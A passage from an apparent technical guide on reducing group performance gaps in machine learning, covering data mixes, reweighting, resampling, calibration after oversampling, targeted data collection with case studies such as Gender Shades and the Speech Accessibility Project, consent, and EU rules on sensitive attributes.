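Rolf and colleagues tested these ideas on five datasets: the skin lesions grouped by age, pictures of animals and vehicles, book reviews from two genres, records of online students with more or less education, and census records of men and women. They kept each training set's size fixed, varied the mix from all one group to all the other, and repeated each run ten times.

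As with the skin lesions, average loss on the other datasets varied little across the middle of the range. For the pictures, it rose sharply when animals made up less than a tenth or more than four fifths of the training set. The best mix always included some of each group and was about the same whether or not the researchers also reweighted the data.

The fitted curves support the general form of the law better than the exact formula for the best mix. That formula assumes the same exponent p for every group, but the estimates often differed. For skin lesions, the estimate was 0.20 for older patients and 0.13 for younger ones. Data from younger patients barely improved results for older patients, though data from older patients did help with younger ones. The law also assumes that extra data never do harm, but when the researchers removed one study's 7,401 images, all benign, from the 16,965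 skin images, results on the other studies improved slightly.

Developers rarely know the constants, but they can estimate them from a small first sample, or pilot. Rolf and colleagues simulated this with the book reviews. They drew 2,500 reviews from each genre, fitted the curves, and computed the mix that should minimise the loss of the worse-served genre. They then drew new training sets of 5,000 to 40,000 reviews with that mix. On average over ten pilots, this mix gave the worse-served genre a lower loss than equal shares or the population's shares did, and it did not raise the average loss.

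However, the individual recommendations varied widely. Across the ten pilots, the recommended share ranged from 0.02% to 4% for a new set of 5,000 reviews, and from 0.002% to 82% for 40,000 reviews. A single pilot is therefore a poor basis for a large purchase, which is another reason to collect in modest batches and measure again after each one.

### Spending a budget

Examples from different groups can also differ in price. *Adaptive Sampling Strategies to Construct Equitable Training Datasets* (Cai, Encarnacion and colleagues, 2022) gives a hypothetical case in which a researcher has $1,000 to label satellite images of forests in four countries. An image costs $2 in country 3 and $1 elsewhere. The model's performance for each country is the square root of that country's effective number of images, with images from other countries counted at 30%. Performance improves slowly for country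 2 because even its own images count only half.

| Plan | Country 1 | Country 2 | Country 3 | Country 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 images from each country | 19.5 | 16.7 | 19.5 | 19.5 | 18.8 |
| Always buy for the worst-served country | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 | 18.8 |
| 500 images each from countries 1 and 4 | 25.5 | 17.3 | 17.3 | 25.5 | 21.4 |

The last plan has the highest average, and country 2 does better than under equal sampling even though none of the images come from there. But countries 2 and 3 do worse than under the plan that buys images for the worst-served country. Cai and colleagues let developers set such priorities by giving some groups' performance more weight.

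When the curves are unknown, Cai and colleagues propose buying data in small batches. After each batch, developers estimate how much each group's performance has recently risen per dollar, and they buy the next batch from the group with the greatest expected weighted gain. Cai and colleagues prove that this method finds the best plan when returns diminish steadily and data from one group don't alter the gains from another's. In simulations, it also worked when data from one group did alter another's gains.

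In 2020, Abernethy and colleagues proposed a simpler rule, to sample next from whichever group the model currently serves worst. This can raise worst-group performance, but it doesn't account for how fast each group improves. Cai and colleagues tried the rule in a simulation of genetic risk scores for people of European and African descent. Their settings happened to make the scores less useful for the European group at every sample size, so the rule spent the whole budget on that group for very little gain. The same would happen with any group whose errors come mainly from noise or bad labels. Developers should look at a group's learning curve before adopting this rule.

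Sometimes they cannot choose people by group at all, only the place where they recruit. Harding, Singh and Kandasamy (2026), in *Learning from Biased and Costly Data Sources*, measure the value of a mixed sample by its effective sample size,

n / (sum over groups of t_g² / α_g),

where t_g is the share that a group should have and α_g is the share it has. In their example, researchers want the average body mass index in a state where 25% of adults are active. A rural clinic has the same mix as the state but charges $2 per person. An urban clinic charges $1, and 80% of its patients are active. With $1,000, the rural clinic alone provides 500 people, and the urban clinic alone provides 1,000 people who are worth only 346. The best plan takes 424 people from the rural clinic and 152 from the urban one, and these 576 are worth about 529.

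Matching the population is therefore slightly worse than oversampling the cheap group and correcting with weights. The 6% gain depends on active people being alike at the two clinics, and inactive people being alike too. A similar assumption would need checking for skin photographs taken with different cameras.

### Importance weights and their price

Reweighting requires only training time, so new data should have to outperform it. The forecast for the invented classifier was that 3,000 more images would raise B's true positive rate from 78% to 84%. If reweighting alone raised it to 81%, the images would account for only three percentage points of the gain instead of all six.

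A group's importance weight is its target share of the data divided by its current share. If 90% of the images come from group A and 10% from group B, developers can give the groups equal influence by multiplying the loss on each image from A by 0.5/0.9 ≈ 0.56 and on each image from B by 0.5/0.1 = 5. On average over many possible training sets, the weighted loss equals the loss on a population that is half A and half B.

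The price is variance, because half of the result now rests on 1,000 images. By the formula above, the effective sample size falls from 10,000 to

10,000 / (0.25/0.9 + 0.25/0.1) = 3,600.

If developers had collected 5,000 images from each group, the effective sample size would be 10,000. Strictly speaking, this calculation applies only to estimating an average, but it shows roughly how much better it is to have the right mix than to imitate it with weights.

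The usual weights are also too large when data are scarce, according to Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing importance weighting in the presence of sub-population shifts*. They analyse a linear model in which two groups share all coefficients except a constant. If the small group has a share α of the training data and a share t of the target population, the total weight it should receive is

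(t + ηα) / (1 + η), where η = σ²(d + 1) / (n · D² · α(1 − α)).

Here σ² is the noise, d is the number of shared coefficients and D is the difference between the two constants. The weight is a compromise between t, which removes bias, and α, which keeps variance low. If α = 0.1, t = 0.5, σ² = 1, D = 1 and d = 99, the small group should have 46% of the weight with 10,000 examples and 29% with 1,000.

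For neural networks, the researchers search for the best weights using held-out data. They combined this search with five existing methods on three datasets, retraining only the network's last layer. The search significantly improved the target measure in 12 of the 15 cases, at a lenient 10% significance level. Most gains were below 1%, and the largest was 5.6%. The search needs enough held-out examples from the small group, and its benefit shrank when the researchers cut the data to 5% of the original.

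Weights can also have little or no effect, because a large network can fit every training example almost perfectly, and changing an example's weight hardly matters once its loss is close to zero. Developers therefore need to stop training early or penalise large coefficients for the weights to have an effect. In Rolf and colleagues' experiments, weighting made little difference to the models for students and census records and made the book-review model worse.

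### Oversampling and undersampling

Instead of changing the loss, developers can draw examples from a small group more often, which is oversampling, or discard examples from a large one, which is undersampling. Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, compared both with more complicated methods. They used CelebA, Waterbirds, a collection of sentence pairs called MultiNLI, and CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled as toxic or not. They balanced cells and not just groups, tried 50 random settings for each method and repeated each setting five times. These are the accuracies in the worst cell, in per cent:

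| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | MultiNLI | CivilComments | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 79.7 | 85.5 | 67.6 | 61.3 | 73.5 |
| Oversampling small cells | 84.3 | 87.6 | 69.6 | 72.0 | 78.4 |
| Undersampling large cells | 85.6 | 89.1 | 68.9 | 71.8 | 78.8 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 86.9 | 87.1 | 78.0 | 69.9 | 80.5 |

Undersampling did about as well as oversampling and trained several times faster. On Waterbirds it had the best result with only 56 images per cell, or 224 of the original 4,795. The networks were pretrained on much larger datasets, which helps explain how so few images could be enough. Idrissi and colleagues also ask whether these benchmarks are too easy.

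All four datasets link the label to an irrelevant attribute, and balancing cells breaks that link. The invented classifier's data has no such link. Undersampling would discard 8,000 images from A and add no information about B. On the curve assumed above, A's miss rate would rise from 10% to 18%. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that existing methods hardly help when a group is merely rare. To help group B, oversampling is worth trying, but undersampling probably isn't.

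Oversampling shows a network the same few examples repeatedly, so it may memorise them. *The Group Robustness is in the Details* (2024) found that worst-group accuracy on CelebA and CivilComments collapsed during long training when labels were balanced by oversampling or larger weights. *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining* (2025) found substantial declines on the same datasets when groups were balanced. Undersampling avoids this problem, but it can remove examples from a cell that is already small. This happened in the 2024 study when the researchers balanced only the labels in Waterbirds, and worst-group accuracy fell.

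Developers can catch such a collapse by checking worst-group accuracy on held-out data during training and keeping the version that scores best. This requires group labels for the held-out data. Idrissi and colleagues found that group labels matter more in the held-out data than in the training data. When they chose settings by average accuracy instead, worst-group accuracy dropped by 10 to 24 points, depending on the method.

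### Training for the worst-served group

Group distributionally robust optimisation, the last method in the table, replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst-served group. Training looks for the model that minimises

max over groups of (average loss in the group).

In practice, the training procedure repeatedly updates each group's weight, raising it when the group's current loss is high. The final weights therefore depend on the losses during training, whereas balancing fixes them in advance.

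This flexibility may explain the method's lead of more than eight points on MultiNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither. Words such as "never" are a misleading cue for contradiction, but they appear in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too drastic for so mild a problem. On Rolf and colleagues' two image datasets, the method also reduced the groups' losses more than importance sampling did, mostly when one group's share was very small.

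A group with a high floor can receive extra weight without improving. Abernethy and colleagues' sampling rule has the same weakness. Results also depend on how developers define the groups. *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (2025) tried several definitions on each of four datasets, with three seeds. For both this method and resampling, worst-group accuracy was higher than with ordinary training under some definitions and lower under others.

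### Oversampling a single cell

Many medical datasets are unbalanced in both label and group. Developers often treat only the label, using SMOTE, the Synthetic Minority Oversampling Technique. SMOTE takes a positive example x, picks a similar positive example x′, and creates a new one at a random point between them:

x_new = x + λ(x′ − x), with λ between 0 and 1.

Interpolation might combine two patients who died, one aged 60 with a heart rate of 100 and one aged 70 with a heart rate of 120, into a new patient aged 65 with a heart rate of 110. This adds variety but no information from outside the dataset. It also assumes that cases between two positives are positive, which is doubtful for photographs, where the average of two lesions is a blur.

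*Subpopulation-specific machine learning prognosis for underrepresented patients with double prioritized bias correction* (Afrose, Song and colleagues, 2022) considers label and group together. One task was to predict deaths in hospital from 14,681 records. Black patients accounted for 9.6% of the records, and 13.5% of all records were for patients who died. The original model correctly predicted 61% of all deaths but only 50% of those among Black patients.

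The researchers, most of them at Virginia Tech, copy only the positive cases from one group, such as Black patients who died. They add between 0 and 19 copies, train a model each time, choose the one that does best on held-out data, and use it only for that group. In a second task, predicting death within five years of a breast cancer diagnosis, the true positive rate rose from 62% to 78% for Asian patients and from 58% to 75% for patients in their forties. SMOTE, applied to all groups together, slightly lowered the rate for both groups. Giving the same cases larger weights worked as well as copying them.

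The results depended on which group's cases they copied. The models built for Black and Hispanic patients correctly predicted only 55% and 58% of deaths among Asian patients, fewer than the original model did. In the hospital task, this pattern was weaker and appeared in three of six groups.

Part of the improvement may come from flagging more people. Copying a group's deaths raises the model's risk estimates for that group, but the researchers chose the alarm cut-off using all patients. Among patients under 30, the model recognised fewer survivors, and the average of the two rates fell. The researchers also tested separate cut-offs for each group and found little benefit. But they chose these partly to limit false alarms, so a lower cut-off might still have caught as many deaths as copying did.

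### Removing harmful examples

Undersampling discards examples at random, although some harm performance more than others. *Improving Subgroup Robustness via Data Selection* (Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much each training example helps or harms performance on each group in a held-out set. The method combines these estimates into one score per example, giving more weight to groups with a high loss, then removes the examples with negative scores and retrains the model. It needs group labels only for the held-out set.

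They tested it on a version of CelebA in which the task is to tell young people from old, and young women and old men are overrepresented. Balancing the groups by undersampling removed 30,000 of the 50,000 images, whereas the new method removed about 10,000. Worst-group accuracy was 56.7% with ordinary training, 68.5% with undersampling, and 75.6% with either oversampling or the new method.

Many of the removed images came from odd combinations such as "young" with "gray hair", and a large fraction of these had wrong labels. Deleting the five worst combinations raised worst-group accuracy to 68.4%. Inspecting the most harmful examples may be as valuable as deleting them, because developers can correct wrong labels. The main drawback is computing time, since the researchers averaged their estimates over 100 training runs.

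Their results also show how much the benefit of undersampling depends on the baseline. On the task of recognising blond hair in CelebA, undersampling raised worst-group accuracy by 42 points in one paper, from 45.9% with ordinary training to 88.3%, and by 6 points in Idrissi and colleagues' experiments, from 79.7% to 85.6%. Idrissi and colleagues used a larger network that had already been trained on other pictures, and they also chose the settings for ordinary training by worst-group accuracy. New data should have to outperform a baseline that developers have tuned just as carefully.

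### Why oversampling distorts probabilities

A model is well calibrated if, among the cases to which it gives a probability of 20%, about 20% turn out to be positive. Oversampling one label destroys this property. Suppose 10 of every 100 lesions with a certain appearance are malignant. If each malignant image counts nine times, the training procedure in effect sees 90 malignant and 90 benign ones, so the model learns a probability of 50%. In general, counting positives k times multiplies the odds by k. Developers can reverse this with

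true probability = r / (r + k(1 − r)),

where r is the model's output. For r = 0.5 and k = 9 the result is 0.1.

In practice, rebalancing can make predicted probabilities much less accurate. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* tested oversampling, undersampling and SMOTE with logistic regression, a simple model that predicts probabilities. All three made the model strongly overestimate the probability of the rarer label. None improved the AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. In *Interpretable machine learning for chronic kidney disease prediction*, SMOTE raised logistic regression's average difference between predicted and observed frequencies from 0.018 to 0.179.

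Carriero and colleagues found a similar pattern with other types of model in 2025. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), the models they trained without a correction were always calibrated at least as well as those trained with one. Yet researchers seldom check calibration. *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026) found that none of the 71 experimental studies it examined used a calibration measure to evaluate a method.

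The formula above does not always work. *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) compared methods on five datasets and found that an adjustment of this type worked after undersampling but not after SMOTE, which changes what the positive examples look like as well as how many there are. When the formula fails, developers have to recalibrate from data by running the finished model on held-out cases with the natural proportion of positives and fitting a curve that maps its outputs to observed frequencies. Platt scaling fits an S-shaped curve with two parameters, so it can work with few cases. Isotonic regression fits any curve that never falls, which is more flexible but needs more data. In Carriero and colleagues' simulations, even recalibration did not always succeed.

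Each subgroup may need its own curve. If developers copied only B's malignant images, the classifier would overestimate the risk mainly in B, and a single curve for all patients would leave B's estimates too high and A's too low. Copying all of B's images, both malignant and benign, would keep the odds of malignancy within B unchanged, so it is the safer choice here.

Recalibration doesn't change how a model ranks cases, so it preserves any real improvement in telling malignant lesions from benign ones. If oversampling has only pushed every score up, developers could catch just as many cancers by lowering the original classifier's cut-off. They can check for this by setting both classifiers to the same false positive rate in group B and comparing how many malignant lesions each catches.

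## Collecting new data from underrepresented groups

New images are worth collecting if group B's learning curve is still falling and a well-tuned reweighted model doesn't fully close the gap. How much they help depends on how developers collect them, and a badly chosen source can make the classifier worse.

### Defining the group and recruiting its members

Developers first have to decide who belongs to the group, and the criteria can vary widely between face datasets. *Evaluation of targeted dataset collection on racial equity in face recognition* (Hong, Kohno and Morgenstern, 2023) uses three collections of face photographs with racial labels. The labels in BUPT are based on nationality and the output of commercial software, those in BFW come from pretrained classifiers, and those in VMER were assigned by hand. The category names also differ ("African", "Black", "African American"), and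 each collection places every person in exactly one of four categories. Collecting "more data from Black people" could therefore mean including different people depending on which collection's labeling method is used.

It seems best to define the group by whatever is likely to affect the model. For skin lesions that is probably skin tone, which a dermatologist can grade, and for a speech recogniser it might be a diagnosis or a first language, which people can report themselves. Software is a poor choice for deciding who belongs to the group because it may make most of its mistakes on the people developers are trying to reach. Developers need to use the same method on the existing data, the new data and the test set.

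A group is often missing from a dataset because its members rarely visit the clinics or use the products that supplied the data, so recruiting harder in the same places may not help. The Speech Accessibility Project at the University of Illinois instead records adults with Parkinson's disease, amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS, a disease of the nerves that control the muscles), cerebral palsy, Down syndrome or a past stroke, all of which can make speech hard for software to recognise. When the project began, the largest database of such speech covered 16 people. The project has since recorded about 1,500.

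The university worked with patient organisations to recruit participants for the Speech Accessibility Project, and its ethics board approved the procedures, according to Zheng, Phukon and colleagues (2025) in *The Interspeech 2025 Speech Accessibility Project Challenge*. Participants record themselves at home on their own devices (*Augmenting Dysarthric Speech Severity Assessment with MOS Supervision*, 2026), so people with limited mobility don't have to travel, and the data includes a natural variety of microphones and rooms.

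Recruitment can create new imbalances within the group. From April to December 2023 the project recruited only people with Parkinson's disease, so they supplied 73.4% of the hours of training speech in an early release. Most intelligibility ratings are also at the mildest level of impairment, although the speech of the most severely affected people is the hardest to recognise. Developers can avoid this by setting separate targets for subgroups that are likely to differ, such as people with different conditions or degrees of severity.

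### Consent, payment and labels

People can only consent to uses they know about. The Speech Accessibility Project shares its recordings first with its funders (Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft) and then with any company or researcher that accepts its data use agreement. A consent form for such a project should cover this sharing, commercial use and the right to withdraw. It should also explain that deleting a recording does not remove its influence from a model already trained on it.

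Payment should reflect the time people give, but how developers pay also affects the data. A clinic that earns a fee for every photograph has a reason to send ten nearly identical pictures of one lesion, whereas a fee per patient encourages it to photograph many different patients.

Labels for new data should follow the same standard as labels for the old data. In the speech project, certified speech-language pathologists rate recordings on a seven-point scale. According to *Time vs. Layer* (2026), the ratings follow the established Mayo Clinic system for describing speech disorders. They cover up to 12 of 45 features per rated recording, such as a harsh voice or imprecise consonants. A shared scale should make scores from different raters roughly comparable.

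Suppose the skin-lesion classifier's old images had labels confirmed by laboratory tissue examination, while a single doctor labelled the new ones by eye. Since all the new images come from group B, B would have more wrong labels than A, and this alone could cause part of the gap to persist. If laboratory results are not available for everyone, the same reviewers can label a shuffled mix of old and new images without being told which are which.

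### How a new clinic becomes a cue

Developers also need to match the sites, devices and share of positive cases across groups. Suppose that 20% of each group's images are malignant in the invented example of 10,000 images, and that the developers buy 3,000 more images of group B from one cancer clinic. Most patients at this clinic were referred by a doctor who was already worried, so 80% of its images are malignant.

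| | Malignant | Benign | Share malignant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing images, group A | 1,800 | 7,200 | 20% |
| Existing images, group B | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| New clinic, group B | 2,400 | 600 | 80% |

The clinic's camera gives its photographs a slight blue tint. A model that called every tinted image malignant and every other image benign would be right on 2,400 + 8,000 = 10,400 of the 13,000 images, or 80%, without using any information about the lesions. In the training data, the odds of malignancy are 16 times as high for tinted images (4:1) as for the others (1:4), so training strongly favors a model that uses the tint.

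Images from the clinics where the classifier will be used on group B patients lack the tint, so the tint would not raise the scores of their malignant lesions. The model may also have learned less about the lesions themselves because it could rely on the tint. A test on images from the new clinic would hide the problem, because the shortcut catches every malignant lesion there. Only the false positive rate, which is also 100%, would reveal it.

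If the developers instead took 600 malignant and 2,400 benign images from the clinic, the tint would no longer predict the label. The classifier might still learn only how group B's lesions look through that one camera. A safer plan is to recruit at several clinics, collect images of both groups at each, and keep the share of malignant lesions the same everywhere. At least one clinic should supply only test images.

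When a clinic cannot provide enough benign images, the balancing weights from the section on checking the cause can help, with the clinic as the factor. Each benign image from the new clinic would then count 3.3 times and each malignant one 0.42 times. This removes the link between clinic and diagnosis, but the 2,400 malignant images would count as only about 1,000, so the developers would lose much of the benefit of the images they paid for.

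### When more sources make results worse

Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found this problem in real hospital data in *When More is Less*. They trained models to predict nine labels using different combinations of four public chest X-ray collections. In 43% of the settings, a model trained on data from two hospitals had lower worst-group accuracy across both than a model trained on data from only one, even though adding the second hospital made the training data more similar to the test data. According to the researchers, this happens because diseases are more common in one hospital's images than in the other's and each hospital leaves recognisable traces in its images, so the model learns to associate the traces with disease. Balancing the data did not always solve the problem.

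The same thing may explain why Rolf and colleagues' skin classifier improved without one study's images. Those images were all benign, so any feature that identified the study also indicated the label.

A new source can do harm even without such a shortcut. In *The Data Addition Dilemma*, Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) studied health records from many hospitals and found that adding a hospital's data could lower both overall accuracy and performance on the worst-served subgroup. They describe a trade-off in which more examples reduce error, but examples from a hospital with different patients or record-keeping habits pull the model away from the population it will serve. They suggest estimating how much a source differs from the target data before adding it.

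Before collecting more data from a new source, developers can request a few hundred examples and train a small classifier to distinguish them from target data with the same label and group. If the classifier does this easily, the examples contain features specific to their source. The source may still be useful, since a new camera can add variety, but developers should train the model with and without it and compare results at clinics that contributed data to neither training set.

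### Face analysis after Gender Shades

The best-known case of companies collecting data to close a gap began with an audit. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The test photographs showed members of parliament, with fairly even numbers of men and women and of people with lighter and darker skin. The products were wrong on up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women but on at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

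The companies received the results in December 2017, and all three released new versions within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini tested these versions on the same pictures in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the difference, in percentage points, between the highest and lowest error rates among the four subgroups.

| | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
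| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, already near zero, hardly changed, so no company closed its gap by making results worse for the best-served subgroup. Amazon's and Kairos's products, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women in August 2018. This suggests that the audit prompted the improvements, though nobody had tested those two products in 2017 for comparison.

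It is unclear whether new data closed the gaps at Microsoft or IBM. Microsoft announced three changes at once in June 2018: it had revised its training and test datasets, started new data collection focused on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier itself. As Axios reported in *IBM releases image data to improve facial recognition AI* (2018), IBM used the location tags on photographs to get a mix of countries, and it prepared a set of 36,000 faces spread equally over ethnicities, genders and ages. But IBM announced these collections for researchers in late June 2018, four months after it had updated its own product.

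None of the companies published a version of its system in which only the training data had changed, so outsiders cannot tell how much the new data contributed. The companies also did not publish the make-up of their new training sets. The size of the improvement depended on how it was measured. IBM reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women on its own copy of the test, while the follow-up audit reported 16.97%. IBM's figure was lower because IBM counted only answers that its system gave with at least 99% confidence.

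The improvement on one task is also weak evidence of improvement on others. In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 face recognition algorithms. When deciding whether two photographs showed the same person, many wrongly matched Asian and African American faces 10 to 100 times more often than white faces, depending on the algorithm.

### Adding faces one group at a time

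Hong and colleagues studied this matching task, called face verification, in a way that does isolate the effect of the training data. They started with photographs of people from a single racial group, then added people in steps, either from the same group or from one other group, and trained a new model at each step. A typical experiment might start with 200 African American people and add 50 East Asian people at a time. Each step added the same number of people whichever group they came from, so comparing the models shows which group's photographs helped more.

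They repeated this for four groups in each of the three datasets and with three types of neural network. For training, BFW had 180 people per group with 25 photographs each, VMER had 400 with 108 each, and BUPT had 5,000 with 18 each. They measured performance by AUROC, which here is the chance that two photographs of the same person get a higher similarity score than two photographs of different people.

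In every dataset and with every type of network, the group with the lowest initial AUROC gained most from photographs of its own members, and adding them narrowed the gap. Abernethy and colleagues' rule of sampling from the worst-served group would therefore have worked well in these datasets.

Every addition improved results for every group, but the gap between groups widened when the new photographs came from the group that already had the best results. In BUPT this was the group labelled Caucasian, even when the initial training set contained no Caucasian faces. In that case, a developer who looked only at head counts would have collected more Caucasian faces and widened the gap.

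The main exception also came from BUPT, where adding African or Caucasian faces improved results for all four groups more than adding Asian or Indian faces did, even in tests on Asian and Indian people. The researchers have no firm explanation. One suspected reason is that Asian and Indian faces fill much more of the picture in the training photographs than in the test photographs, but the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for this. In VMER, by contrast, each group gained most from its own data, though this advantage shrank as the initial training set grew.

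These results probably overstate what a typical developer would gain, because the initial training sets contained only one group, whereas the skin-lesion classifier already has 1,000 images from group B. No addition did harm, but that may not hold for medical data. Both photographs in each test pair came from the same racial group, so recognising the group could not help a model decide whether the two faces matched. In medical data, recognising the hospital can help a model guess the diagnosis.

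### The Speech Accessibility Project

In 2025 the speech project's organisers held a competition with about 415 hours of recordings from 524 people. The main measure was the word error rate, the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. The final test used speakers and sentences that were not in the training data. The baseline, OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper large-v2 without further training, had an error rate of 17.82%. The best of the 22 teams reached 8.11%. The Speech Accessibility Project identifies that team as a group from Toyohashi University of Technology in Japan.

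New recordings were not the only difference. The winners started from another model, Nvidia's Parakeet, cut long recordings into sentences, and averaged the weights of several trained versions. The choice of starting model can matter a great deal, since the newer Whisper large-v3 did worse than the baseline. Zheng and colleagues' results do, however, allow two closer comparisons, in which the starting model stays the same. These are word error rates in per cent:

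| Starting model | Without the project's data | Best entry built on it |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 17.82 | 10.51 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 22.81 | 10.03 |

Both entries also used other techniques, such as filtering out transcribed text that nobody had said, but fine-tuning on the recordings probably accounts for much of the gain. The results are another reason not to judge a dataset by head counts. People with Parkinson's disease supplied about three quarters of the speech, yet the top five teams' average error rate was 10.06% for them and 7.36% for people with ALS. The baseline's error rate was about 17% for both groups. Zheng and colleagues suggest the gap arose because the ALS speakers in the test varied less.

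A second competition followed in 2026. The Speech Accessibility Project describes its data as larger and balanced between conditions, but only 13 of the 193 speakers in the two hidden test sets have Parkinson's disease. The project also added a track for live transcription and made character error rate the main measure because it agrees better with human judgements. Because the data and main measure changed, the error rates of the two competitions are not comparable.

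One entry comes much closer to isolating the effect of the recordings. In *Fine-Tuning a Transducer for Impaired Speech*, Nguyen, Dinh and Phan (2026) fine-tuned the same Parakeet model that had won in 2025, using about 950 hours of recordings from more than 1,100 speakers. Fine-tuning cut the model's character error rate on 41 new speakers from 12.16% to 6.09%. On the first hidden test set, their best entry had an error rate of 7.81%, against 15.26% for the official baseline. The organisers had not yet released results for the second hidden test set when the paper appeared in November 2026.

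Nguyen and colleagues then looked at which speakers gained. They grouped 124 new speakers by how well Whisper, a separate system, understood them, and counted only sentences that did not occur in the training data. This table shows character error rates, again in per cent, for a model from a single fine-tuning run:

| Whisper's error rate for the speaker | Before | After | Share of errors removed |
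|---|---|---|---|
| Below 5 | 2.4 | 1.9 | 20 |
| 5 to 15 | 5.6 | 4.0 | 27 |
| 15 to 30 | 17.0 | 10.9 | 36 |
| 30 or more | 51.9 | 30.6 | 41 |

Recognition improved most, in both relative and absolute terms, for the speakers the software had recognized least accurately, although it still gets almost a third of their characters wrong. For the mildest group, the improvement is so small that it could be due to chance.

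Restricting the test to new sentences was important because participants read many of the same prompts, so a test recording can contain a sentence that someone else read in the training data. Fine-tuning cut the error rate by 84% on these repeated sentences (from 16.18% to 2.58%), but by only 35% on new ones (from 9.89% to 6.42%). Part of the difference arises because repeated prompts are often short commands, but a test full of familiar sentences would still have greatly overstated how much the new data help in free conversation.

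Nguyen and colleagues did not fine-tune the same model on an equal amount of typical speech, so some of the gain could come from the model adapting to the project's prompts and transcription style. That seems unlikely to explain why the speakers who were hardest to recognize gained most, but only a size-matched comparison could show how much this adaptation contributes.

Companies also need to know whether the new data harm other users. Microsoft reported accuracy gains of 18% to 60%, depending on the speaker's disability, after adding the project's recordings to the training data for its Azure speech service. It compared the new model with the one already in use, ran its standard tests on typical speech, and adjusted the training so that accuracy on typical speech stayed the same or rose slightly. Microsoft helps to fund the project and did not give the error rates behind its percentages,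 so the figures deserve some caution. Both checks are still worth copying, which for the skin-lesion classifier would mean testing group A again after every batch of images from group B.

### Consent failures in face datasets

Pressure to diversify data quickly can lead developers to take it without asking. After the Gender Shades audit, IBM built its Diversity in Faces dataset from photographs that people had uploaded to Flickr under Creative Commons licences. The licences allowed reuse, but the uploaders could not have known that their photographs would be used in face recognition research, and the people shown in them might not have known about the upload.

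Such failures are hard to undo once others have copied the data. BUPT, the largest dataset in Hong and colleagues' study, takes its pictures from image searches and from MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of faces from the web. Microsoft withdrew MS-Celeb-1M in 2019, but researchers kept using datasets derived from it.

Hong and colleagues also point out that collection can harm the people it is meant to help, because some governments use face recognition to watch minorities. A group for which a system has a high error rate may have good reasons not to want it made more accurate. Developers should therefore ask members of the group whether they want the product improved before recruiting them for data collection.

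FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, shows that images can be collected with consent. Sony AI released it in 2025 with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The participants gave informed consent, were paid, described their own attributes and can withdraw their images later. The dataset's small size also reflects how difficult this kind of collection is. FHIBE is far too small to replace BUPT for training, since BUPT has 1.3 million images of 28,000 people. Sony AI designed FHIBE for testing models, where a few thousand carefully documented images can be enough.

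### EU law on sensitive attributes

Developers need to know who belongs to which group to find and correct a gap, but European data protection law restricts the use of this kind of information. Its "special categories" of personal data include racial or ethnic origin, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. Even so, a photograph of a patient's lesion counts as health data whatever group the patient belongs to.

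The EU's AI Act originally allowed only providers of high-risk AI systems (the companies that develop them) to process such data to correct bias. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), published on 24 July 2026 and now in force, replaced this rule with Article 4a, which also covers providers of other AI systems and models, as well as deployers (the organisations that use AI systems). These added groups may process the data only if the bias is likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights or to lead to illegal discrimination.

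In February 2026 the EU's data protection authorities had asked lawmakers to keep the existing test of strict necessity, as the National Law Review reported in *EDPB-EDPS Issue Joint Opinion on Simplifying AI Rule Implementation* (2026). The final text keeps it. Processing must be exceptional and strictly necessary, and six conditions apply in addition to ordinary data protection law:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, cannot do the job effectively.
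- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect privacy, for example by replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The developers delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- Their records explain why they needed the data and why other data would not have been enough.

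Under the first condition, developers need a reason to believe synthetic data would fail, and a small experiment is better evidence than an assertion. The fourth makes it difficult to pool group labels between hospitals or give them to an outside auditor on this legal basis. The fifth complicates later checks, because a gap can reopen when the model or its users change, and developers may then need to collect the attributes again from a new test sample.

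Article 4a gives permission but does not require anyone to look for bias. Article 10 separately requires providers of high-risk systems to do so, but the same reform postponed the deadlines for those systems to 2027 and 2028, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). The permission already applies, so providers can start correcting their systems before that duty takes effect.

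## Generating synthetic examples for the group

Developers who cannot recruit enough members of a group can train a generator to produce the missing examples. Producing the images takes little compute. Moroianu, Bluethgen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models*, produced and checked 565,154 chest X-rays in the equivalent of 360 hours on one graphics processor. How much a classifier can learn from such images depends on where the generator's information about the group comes from.

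### Where the information comes from

Kulynych and colleagues call augmentation "bootstrapped" when the generator learns only from the training set that developers want to improve. Augmentation can instead use external sources, which include outside images, outside models, and expert knowledge written as rules.

Suppose developers train a bootstrapped generator on the invented skin-lesion images, and none of the 1,000 images from group B shows a melanoma on the sole of the foot. The generator then has no example of how such a melanoma looks in group B, however many images it produces. Information theory states the limit in general form:

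information about patients in the synthetic images ≤ information about patients in the training set.

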